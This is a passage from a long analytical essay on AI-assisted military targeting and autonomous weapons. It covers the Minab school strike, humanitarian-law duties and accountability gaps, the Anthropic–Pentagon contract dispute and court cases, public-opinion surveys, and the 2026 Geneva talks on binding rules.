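The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which involved no AI, supports the claim that software did not have to cause the error. An American bomber hit the embassy that May, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the agency had used a faulty method to locate the intended target, a Yugoslav arms office, and that databases still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer's doubts about the target did not stop the strike. The staff had far fewer targets to check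 than Central Command had in 2026.

The claim that software could not have corrected the error is much weaker, and some of the evidence for the human-error view contradicts it. Albergotti writes that a closer look at satellite imagery or a simple internet search could have prevented the disaster, and that AI can take in far more information than people can. Computer vision is well suited to comparing two photographs of a compound and flagging a new wall. If the New Arab's account of the alerts is right, software had already produced a useful warning and people overrode it.

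More importantly, approval is meant to stop a bad strike no matter who or what made the mistake. An officer who refuses a target because its file is out of date has done the job, whether a person or a program failed to update it. Calling Minab a human failure is therefore compatible with Mysyshyn's point, because the people who failed included those whose approval was supposed to be the safeguard.

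Speed also matters here, even if no algorithm misread anything. Suppose, using invented rates, that one target in 1,000 is a school or similar site and the final check catches half of these. A force that strikes 100 targets a day will then hit one such site every 20 days. At 1,000 targets a day, it will hit one every two days, even though the database and the reviewers are no worse. To keep the number of such strikes constant, the force would have to cut its error rate by nine-tenths as it sped up. The reported cuts to civilian-harm staff would tend to raise that rate.

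### The findings the Pentagon has not released

A force should find out that an approval was wrong during assessment, the last step of the targeting cycle. Within a week of the Minab strike, staff had finished the first two stages of the standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States had hit the school. Cohen's sources said that by early July commanders had not ordered the third stage, a full review of the intelligence. They also said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned in interviews, while other commanders were still approving strikes on Iran.

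A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the separate independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the delay came from failures that went back years and needed further examination. That is a plausible reason for delaying a final report on who was at fault. It would not have prevented anyone from sending other targeting staff a short warning about old entries in the same database, and perhaps somebody did.

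The investigator submitted a report to Central Command in April. Lawmakers demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump told Fox News that month, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November, after the elections, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

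The report might establish whether the approver saw the alerts, how long the file was open, and how many other targets the approver cleared that day. Software like Maven could record all of this automatically. If it did, the Pentagon can already count how many of the first thousand targets approvers refused.

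## Why the law looks for a responsible person

If the Pentagon ever publishes its findings on Minab, lawyers will want to know what the people who approved the strike knew at the time. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places duties on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, so a drone cannot violate it. The main rules are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts most of the basic duties as binding customary law.

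### Three duties in attack

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets this law, explains three duties in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at that moment. A tank nearly always qualifies, but a hotel qualifies only while troops are using it. Whoever decides therefore needs to know how an object is currently being used as well as what it looks like. In cases of doubt, the Protocol requires attackers to presume that people, and objects normally used for civilian purposes, are civilian.

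People are harder to judge than objects because a fighter who is wounded or surrendering becomes protected within seconds. In sensor data, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it to fire. There is also no single agreed signal for surrender. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk.

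Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Both are forecasts. Lawyers judge them by what a reasonable commander would have concluded at the time, so an attack can be unlawful even if it kills nobody.

The duty to take precautions means attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. The duty continues during the attack, and the ICRC thinks instructions issued beforehand cannot satisfy it by themselves.

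### A rocket launcher beside a block of flats

A drone might find a rocket launcher parked beside a block of flats, and software might estimate that a strike would kill four civilians. If a programmer had set a limit of five deaths, the drone would be allowed to attack.

Many commanders would accept four deaths, and perhaps more, to strike the launcher if it is about to fire 20 rockets into a crowded town. If it has run out of rockets and broken down, four deaths could well be excessive. The limit permits both strikes because it is based only on the harm.

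The programmer could add a score for military advantage and allow a strike whenever

expected civilian deaths ≤ *k* × military advantage

Someone then has to choose *k*, which amounts to deciding how many civilian lives a launcher is worth. The law provides no figure. The advantage of destroying the launcher also changes with the campaign. If friendly troops will cross a bridge within its range at dawn, the strike matters much more tonight than it will tomorrow night.

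The estimate of harm has similar problems. Four expected deaths could mean that four people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 10 percent chance of killing 40. If the blast would cut the power to a hospital, foreseeable deaths there count too, even if they happen days later.

What should count as one attack is also debatable. The ICRC gives the example of loitering munitions that destroy radars as part of a larger assault on an enemy's air defences. The attacker may judge each strike's advantage in light of that assault, so the software would need information about the plan as well as the target.

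Armed forces use casualty thresholds, often to determine who must approve a strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US commanders had to refer a strike expected to kill 30 or more civilians to the defence secretary or the president. The limits Israeli officers described for Gaza seem to have worked more like permission to strike. An officer who approves a strike because it is expected to kill fewer than 15 civilians has applied a limit without weighing those deaths against the military advantage.

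One might answer that a commander who sets *k* each morning, for one kind of target in one area, has done the weighing and left only the arithmetic to the software. The main dispute over autonomous weapons is how far ahead a commander can do this weighing.

### Whether a person must approve each attack

No treaty explicitly requires a person to approve each strike. Some argue that the law still requires a judgment close to the time of the attack, because the facts can change quickly. Human Rights Watch has campaigned against fully autonomous weapons since 2012, partly because it doubts that machines can make qualitative judgments such as whether an attack is proportionate. It has since extended its concern to software that only advises people. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), its briefing for talks in Geneva in June, draws on its research into Israel's targeting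 tools and its work on autonomous weapons.

Some military officers have read the law similarly. Brian Burridge, a British air chief marshal, wrote that the law expects the person "at the end of the delivery chain" to make the final judgment on proportionality (quoted in DiNapoli, *The End of the Loop*, 2026).

The US also holds that the duties bind people, but reaches a different conclusion. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual says that weapons have no legal obligations and need not make legal determinations. On this view, a commander who understands a well-tested weapon and launches it within suitable limits has already exercised the judgment the law requires. Horowitz told ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that American and international law essentially require human responsibility and accountability for the use of force, a requirement that does not rule out a weapon that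 nobody can recall.

Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, wants the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgment across the whole engagement, instead of concentrating on what an operator can do after activation. Mitt Regan of Georgetown University also thinks the usual focus on the last moments of targeting is too narrow. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War* (2026), he describes an AI weapon as part of a system of people, machines and institutional rules.

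The ICRC is closer to the American view than its reputation suggests. It holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates the weapon, so the person must judge the attack's lawfulness at that point. But the person must be satisfied that every strike the weapon could carry out while active would be lawful, whatever triggers it and wherever it lands. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits.

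A simple calculation shows why the limits matter. Suppose that a civilian truck resembling the target enters a munition's search area at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one turns up is

1 − e^(−trucks per hour × hours of searching)

The chance is about 2.5 percent for a munition that searches for 15 minutes and 45 percent for one that searches for six hours. A commander might reasonably accept the first risk if the software can usually tell the trucks apart, but accepting the second means relying much more heavily on the software to do so. A larger search area also raises the chance, because more trucks will enter it.

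The ICRC would therefore limit how long such weapons operate, how far they range and how many strikes they make. It would ban weapons that target people and allow the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, in places without civilians. It wants these limits in a treaty, and complained when a UN conference in November 2026 did not agree to start negotiating one right away.

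The American reading seems to fit the text of the law better. Navies have used automatic guns and homing missiles for decades, and few governments argue that the lack of human approval for each shot makes them unlawful. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about what the existing rules require. But the American reading works only if the commander could foresee what the weapon would do. That may be easy on the open sea, but in a town a truck carrying soldiers can be carrying a family a few hours later, so a judgment made earlier in the day may be out of date.

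The duty of precautions gives a more direct argument for keeping a person involved. According to the ICRC, an attacker cannot excuse a failure to prevent civilian harm by saying the chosen weapon was too fast or too autonomous to stop. If the attacker could feasibly have used a weapon that let a person intervene, they may have been required to. A unit with fibre-optic drones, which pilots can turn away in the last second, would then find it hard to defend sending an autonomous drone into a street. The same unit might have a better defence for using one 200 km behind the front, where no link to a pilot works. If autonomous drones came to make fewer mistakes than pilots, the duty could favour the autonomous drones.

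Diplomats have looked for wording that covers all of these positions. In April 2026 the chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", as quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). The US government could read "context-appropriate" as allowing that judgement to be made at launch, while Human Rights Watch could read "control" as requiring more.

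DiNapoli, an American military lawyer, thinks the Pentagon should adopt "meaningful human control" for targeting because its practice already amounts to that, though in a disjointed way. He objects to the "loop" wording because it sets no minimum for the quality of a person's involvement. Whether someone is in the loop also depends on how the task is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but only on the loop if the task is keeping a distance.

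### Who answers for a wrongful strike

If a commander sends an autonomous munition to attack military trucks and it destroys a bus full of civilians, four parties might be held responsible.

| Party | What someone would have to show | How responsibility could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Intent to attack civilians or, in some courts, recklessness | The operator expected it to hit a military truck |
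| Commander, for others' crimes | The commander knew or should have known, and did not act | No subordinate committed a crime |
| Developer | Knowing help with a crime, or carelessness in a civil case | The law shields military contractors |
| State | A breach by its armed forces, whatever any individual intended | No court can hear the case |

The International Criminal Court can convict people who intentionally direct attacks at civilians, or who launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops shelled and sniped at Sarajevo. An operator who trusted a well-tested munition would probably be innocent under either standard, but one who launched a munition near a bus station after hearing that it confused buses with trucks might be guilty under the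 tribunal's.

The commander can commit the same crimes by giving the order. Command responsibility also makes the commander liable for failing to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates. Under the Protocol, the commander must have known of the crimes or had information that should have led them to that conclusion. The International Criminal Court's statute also covers commanders who should have known. But a munition isn't a subordinate and cannot intend anything, so if everybody in the unit acted in good faith, there is no crime for the commander to have prevented. Critics of autonomous weapons call this a responsibility gap.

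Defenders reply that commanders already answer for how their units use dangerous equipment. If a commander learns that a munition has hit a bus and then launches another of the same type, the commander can't claim to be surprised when it makes a similar mistake. The gap in responsibility is therefore widest for the first mistake, and it narrows as long as reports of mistakes reach the people who order the next strikes.

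Software could help with those reports. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that an AI system can record the information it considered and the options it rejected. Such a record gives investigators evidence against a commander, but it is less useful if the armed force that owns it decides who may read it. The essay also accepts that the machines' behaviour may not be predictable enough, which keeping records would not fix.

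The unpredictability of its software might not protect a developer in an ordinary civil court. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that negligence depends on whether someone could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would come about. If a company knows that its software sometimes behaves unexpectedly, that behavior is part of the foreseeable risk. But a court may never consider foreseeability in a case brought by a victim of war. The 1988 US Supreme Court decision *Boyle v. United Technologies* protects contractors who built equipment to reasonably precise government specifications and warned of the dangers they knew about. It isn't clear how that would apply to targeting software that changes every few weeks.

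A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. The Protocol makes each warring party responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation where the case demands it, but victims can seldom enforce this. In 1996, eight years after the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

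Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, calls for rules that reach beyond individual intent, citing the deaths in Zaporizhzhia among other cases. State responsibility already reaches that far in principle, so victims may more urgently need a court or fund where they can use it. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would have to pay for serious violations even if no individual was guilty of a war crime.

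Much of the responsibility gap exists even without autonomous weapons. In the Kabul strike of August 2021, an American crew hit a white Toyota that analysts had followed for about eight hours and believed was carrying explosives. The strike killed an aid worker and nine members of his family, including seven children. A child was visible in the surveillance video about two minutes before the launch, but only to someone looking for one. The Air Force's inspector general found confirmation bias and communication failures, but no violation of the law. The Pentagon punished nobody, although people had approved every step.

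A critic of autonomous weapons could accept this and still object to making the problem worse. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) disputes that mistakes in war, by people or by AI, must always leave accountability gaps. States could, for example, punish gross negligence more often. They have generally been reluctant to punish their own soldiers for it, and seem unlikely to be stricter about mistakes made by the soldiers' machines.

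### The person who takes the blame

Responsibility can also fall on someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Much of the early blame fell on the operators and pilots, although the design of the automation had contributed.

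An article in The Cove describes a fictional officer who could end up in that position. At 2:47 in the morning, an ally's software recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. The officer has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal adviser has 30 of those seconds. Neither built the software or has met the analysts who spent 16 hours studying the target. If the strike kills a family, the log will show the officer's name beside the approval.

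A criminal court would probably acquit such an officer, who neither intended nor foresaw the deaths. But superiors don't have to prove intent to end the officer's career, and newspapers can name a culprit without any proof. A junior officer can therefore take the blame for an approval even when nobody is legally guilty. Having someone to blame also suits the institution, which may be one reason, though not a very creditable one, that armed forces keep the approval step. Elish's theory cannot establish that this is their motive, and an officer who expects to be blamed may refuse more of the doubtful strikes, which is part of the purpose of approval.

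Matching the officer's blame to their control would mean giving them more control over the decision. An article in The Cove proposes five questions for the legal adviser to put to the commander. One is whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. The last is what the commander would ask with ten more seconds, and if that would be something important, the commander should probably take the time to ask it. The article also calls for a second person to authorize riskier strikes and reminds officers that they can say no.

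### Whether killing by machine offends dignity

If autonomous weapons became extremely accurate, the arguments so far would be much weaker, but the argument from dignity would not. On the web page introducing its paper, the ICRC objects that leaving life-and-death decisions to machines diminishes the moral agency of those who use them and the human dignity of those they attack. On this view, nobody should die because a sensor matched a pattern, without any person having considered whether to kill them. The argument covers enemy soldiers as well as civilians, but it hardly applies to a gun that shoots down missiles.

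Schwarz (2026) adds in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* that the word "responsibility" implies a relation between people, because it comes from the Latin for pledging something in return. Those who use force have to answer to the people they harm as humans, and they cannot do so if they treat those people as data points. *Crimes of Dispassion* warns that systematic violence was a feature of colonial warfare and genocide.

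Critics answer that people killed in war have never received much consideration. An artillery crew firing at a grid reference doesn't consider the individuals there, and a soldier who kills out of hatred hardly respects the victim's dignity. Heller (2023) argues that nearly every critique of autonomous weapons compares them with an idealised human, who perceives accurately and understands rationally. Real soldiers get tired and frightened, and sometimes want revenge. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, goes further and expects well-designed autonomous weapons to make the use of force more ethical.

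Heller also complains that people speak as if machines "decide" to kill the way a person does. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) replies that the objection doesn't depend on machines deciding like people. It argues that a machine is taking over a role people believed required human judgment, and that this change matters morally whatever happens inside the machine.

Suppose that human-approved strikes in a campaign would kill ten civilians and autonomous strikes would kill six. Someone who treats dignity as one value among others has to say whether it is worth four more deaths, and most people would probably say no. Someone who treats it as an absolute limit, like the ban on torture, can consistently refuse to make the comparison, but the families of those four people could fairly ask whose dignity human approval had protected.

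The argument is more persuasive as a standard for how people decide. If a person's dignity requires that somebody seriously consider whether to kill them, 20 seconds spent confirming that a named target is male does not meet that requirement. Anyone who rejects autonomous weapons on these grounds should object almost as strongly to that kind of approval.

### A mistaken order in Afghanistan

Ray Ramos defends human judgment, although he has more reason than most to doubt it. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), he describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst in August 2009. They were 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight and had already taken casualties. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. After his snipers reported movement through their scopes and his machine-gun team confirmed it, Ramos authorised them to fire.

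They hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a bullet and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos remembers immediately telling his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

The episode is weak evidence that people judge targets better than machines. Every report agreed, so another officer hearing the same reports would probably have given the same order. The reports may not have been independent, because men who expect an approaching enemy are more likely to see one in distant movement, especially when exhausted. Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

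Ramos bases his case against letting the machine decide on other examples. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window could be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot. Soldiers infer intent from context, he says, whereas "AI computes; it does not judge". He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but thinks that AI structurally cannot replace people in close combat on the ground. His examples show that the task is hard, but not that AI is inherently incapable of it. Soldiers also misread such scenes, and software interprets context much better than it did even a few years ago.

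Ramos's conduct afterwards supports a different argument for keeping a person in the decision. His commander knew at once who had given the order and could ask him what he had heard, why he had believed it and what he would do next time. No court was involved, and firing on one's own side by mistake is not a war crime. Ramos answered to the men he had led, which is close to what Schwarz means by responsibility.

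An officer who launches an autonomous drone can also say "my decision and my responsibility", but how much the words mean depends on what the officer could have done differently. Ramos could have held fire for a minute and asked every squad to report its position, whereas an officer whose drone picked the target after the link failed could only have decided not to launch it.

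## Who presses to keep or loosen human approval

Governments also want people involved in the decision because a single strike can start or widen a war. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike about ten minutes before it was due. He said it would have killed about 150 people, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He could stop it that late only because the strike still depended on people who took orders.

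### Commanders and governments

Leaders control escalation partly by setting rules of engagement, the orders on when, where and against whom their forces may fire, and partly by keeping some approvals for themselves. A radar-seeking munition might detect a radar just across the border of a neutral country. Its software may have the border on its map, but it probably won't have any information that ministers are about to persuade that country to switch the radar off.

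Better communications have often let leaders take over decisions that officers on the spot used to make. Lyndon Johnson and a few advisers picked many of the bombing targets in North Vietnam over Tuesday lunches at the White House. In May 1975, after Cambodian forces seized the American ship Mayaguez, a pilot radioed that there might be Westerners on a fishing boat below. The message reached President Ford in a meeting, and he decided not to sink the boat, which turned out to be carrying the ship's crew. In 1999 several NATO governments reviewed sensitive targets in the air war over Kosovo.

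On the first night of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, a Predator drone followed a convoy thought to be carrying the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar. By most accounts General Franks, watching from Florida, would not let aircraft bomb the building where Omar seemed to have stopped, and Omar escaped.

These cases are well known partly because such senior people were involved, so they don't prove a general trend. Approval has also moved back down the chain of command. President Obama tightened the rules for drone strikes outside war zones in 2013, Trump loosened them in 2017, Biden took decisions back to the White House in 2021, and Trump loosened the rules again in 2025. Satellite links made central approval possible throughout those 12 years, but politicians decided whether to use it.

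No president could look at 1,000 targets a day, so leaders tend to keep the most sensitive ones and delegate the rest under written limits. Field commanders may have mixed feelings about this, because a video link that lets headquarters refuse a strike can make them lose a target like Omar. Some might prefer a weapon they can launch under their own authority and headquarters can't call back.

### The fear of a faster rival

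One argument for loosening human approval is that an enemy that doesn't wait for it might shoot first. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said that the country might face a competitor more willing to delegate authority to machines, and would then have to decide how to compete. The argument is most convincing where seconds matter, as in missile defence, but armed forces have already delegated much of the firing to machines in such cases.

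Delegating first also carries a risk. In a hypothetical strait, armed drone boats from two rival navies meet 20 times a day. One navy lets its boats fire without human approval, and they fire by mistake in one encounter in 10,000. Over 100 days, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is about 18 percent. If the other navy has kept human approval, an officer then decides whether to shoot back. If both navies delegate, with the same error rate, the chance rises to about 33 percent, and the boats under attack return fire before anyone ashore knows the attack was a mistake.

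A navy can gain from keeping human approval even if its rival has dropped it, but it may lose boats when an attack is real. In a crisis, both sides think a real attack is more likely and so have more reason to switch to automatic fire, just when a mistake would do the most damage. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND Corporation, 2020) describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, though one game cannot show how often this would happen.

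Neither side can easily check what the other has done, because a drone like the Harop looks the same whether its automatic mode is on or off. A cautious government might therefore keep the approval rule but buy weapons with an automatic mode and leave it switched off, since it could turn the mode on an hour after its rival did. This may be one reason the rule has lasted alongside so much investment in weapons that could attack without human approval.

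### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies have some influence because they now supply much of the AI that armed forces use. The US military began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract.

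Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post on a later court opinion. These terms did not keep Claude out of targeting, since it was part of the Maven platform during the Iran war. Anthropic was defending the requirement that a human make the decision, but its two prohibitions set no standard for how carefully the person had to make it.

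On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth told the Pentagon to require "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until the 27th to accept the language. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

The government's response went well beyond cancelling a contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Hegseth issued orders on 27 February and 3 March that designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and barred defence contractors from any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The war on Iran began on 28 February, the day after the first orders. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department at most 180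 days to remove the company's products.

The Pentagon and Anthropic both said they wanted a human role. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might one day prove necessary for defence, but that current models weren't reliable enough to run them. The two sides disagreed about who should be able to enforce the limit.

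The Pentagon argues that elected governments and the law should decide how the military uses a tool. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the administration, Thayer (2026) argues that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" if it reserves control over lawful military uses. For example, a commander might build a plan around software and then find that the supplier considers one step of the plan autonomous warfare. Anthropic could reply that "lawful" gives little protection, because US law does not require a person to approve each strike and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive.

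The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker one for calling Anthropic a security risk. Notice & Comment, a law blog, points out that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement but instead relied on a rarely used statute. Anthropic's position also has a weakness, because a contract clause binds only one supplier and the military can replace that supplier.

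Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocks the designation for now | 8 April: refuses to suspend the designation |
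| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Next step | The government had appealed the March ruling | On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin called the government's record supporting its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk "slim". She found that the company's products were not a meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

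The judges in Washington gave the Pentagon more latitude. In April they weighed fairly limited financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing military AI purchases "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, two of the three judges found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk that the law covers. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

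Anthropic argues in its petition that the appeals court's decision to uphold the designation gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the company never got the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Until it does, the Pentagon can rely on the designation. The case is about the government's power over its suppliers, so neither outcome would settle whether software may select targets.

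Other companies accepted different terms. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly agreed to all lawful uses of its Grok model. OpenAI also accepted lawful use as the general standard, with limits. The published part of its contract bars the military from using its system to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The clause is only as strict as those rules, which don't require human approval of each attack.

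OpenAI also sets a technical limit by giving the military access to its models only through the cloud. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes the company's national security chief as saying this keeps the models from being "integrated directly into weapons systems". That would rule out putting a model on a drone that has to finish its attack after losing its link. But it would not by itself stop a model in a data centre from choosing a target and sending the coordinates to a drone that is still connected.

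### What the public accepts

Officials have a political reason to promise a human decision, because large majorities say they want one. People are less strict about particular weapons, though.

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate), ranging from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention". Separately, they said how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The table gives average answers for eight of the countries.

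| Country | AI identifies targets for air strikes | AI system destroys enemy units by itself | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
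| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, including China, where support for the six together was highest, at 5.39. But the system's average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. People in the other countries tended to find it at least somewhat appropriate, but they also agreed strongly with a principle that seems to forbid it.

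Some respondents may have assumed that "enemy units" meant equipment, or that a person had switched the system on and so remained in control. Jungherr and colleagues also note that they described a defensive system, and an offensive one might well have scored lower. Many people had no opinion about the autonomous system. Across the eight countries, between 10 and 33 percent did not rate it, compared with 4 to 10 percent who did not respond to the principle.

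A person's general view of AI best predicted their support for its military use. Each extra point of belief in AI's benefits to society went with 0.45 points more support for military AI, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of willingness to use military force. Moral opposition to autonomous weapons was almost unrelated to support for the six uses together, but it predicted lower ratings for the autonomous system. Surprisingly, people who thought AI was riskier were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that these people may expect rivals to use it anyway, but the survey can't test that.

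Experiments offer some support for this explanation. In a survey of 2,500 Americans, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel's *AI on the Battlefield* (2025) found that people became more supportive of lethal autonomous weapons when told that rivals or allies were already developing them. In a 2018 American poll cited in *Adopting AI* (2023), support for AI weapons rose from 30 to 45 percent if adversaries developed them. Both asked about an enemy developing such weapons. An enemy's use of them might change opinions more, though people who had seen the results might also be more willing to ban them.

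Public support for autonomous weapons seems to depend less on who the enemy is than on what capabilities it has. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, and found that it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. People in all four countries reacted similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target.

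Campaigners often cite a December 2018 poll in 26 countries, in which 61 percent opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 22 percent supported them. Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign that commissioned the poll. The 2026 survey doesn't show that opposition has since collapsed, because its questions and countries were different. DiGiuseppe and colleagues also found that hearing about foreign competition did not reduce support for international cooperation to limit AI weapons. Voters may therefore want both the weapons for their own country and a treaty against them, and several governments behave in roughly the same way.

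### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

States have mostly discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and some mines. Its members held their first informal meeting on the subject in May 2014 and set up a formal expert group in 2016. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles, including one that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. At a conference in 2021, they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 they told the expert group to draft elements of an agreement without settling whether it would be binding.

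Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto but resolutions are not binding. In December 2023, 152 states, including the United States, voted for a resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons. Four states, including Russia, voted against it, and China abstained. In November 2025, the United States voted against a similar resolution.

The treaty's members met again in Geneva in November 2026. Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. None of these seven is a leading maker of AI weapons, so they would give up little and might be safer if others held back. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026),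 while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Russia objected to the rules of procedure, which forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Diplomats spent much of the last night arguing over a few words. After four in the morning on 21 November, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but left open whether it would be legally binding.

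The United States and Russia both avoided committing to binding rules on autonomous weapons. Both want more freedom to develop them, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and Russia has long maintained that existing law is sufficient.

China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. It later defined unacceptable weapons so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. China can support a treaty on those terms without giving up much, and can criticise the United States for opposing one.

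Campaigners called the result a "watered-down mandate", ABC News reported. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a significant achievement but acknowledged that the glass was either half full or half empty.

Some observers want the willing states to negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those states could write a much clearer rule, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither of the earlier treaties. Five countries near Russia, including Poland and Finland, have recently left the mine treaty because they feared an attack. A ban on autonomous weapons could lose members for the same reason.

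### Why vague wording lasts

These governments can all endorse a human role because they don't have to say what the human does. They would agree on much less if the wording became more exact.

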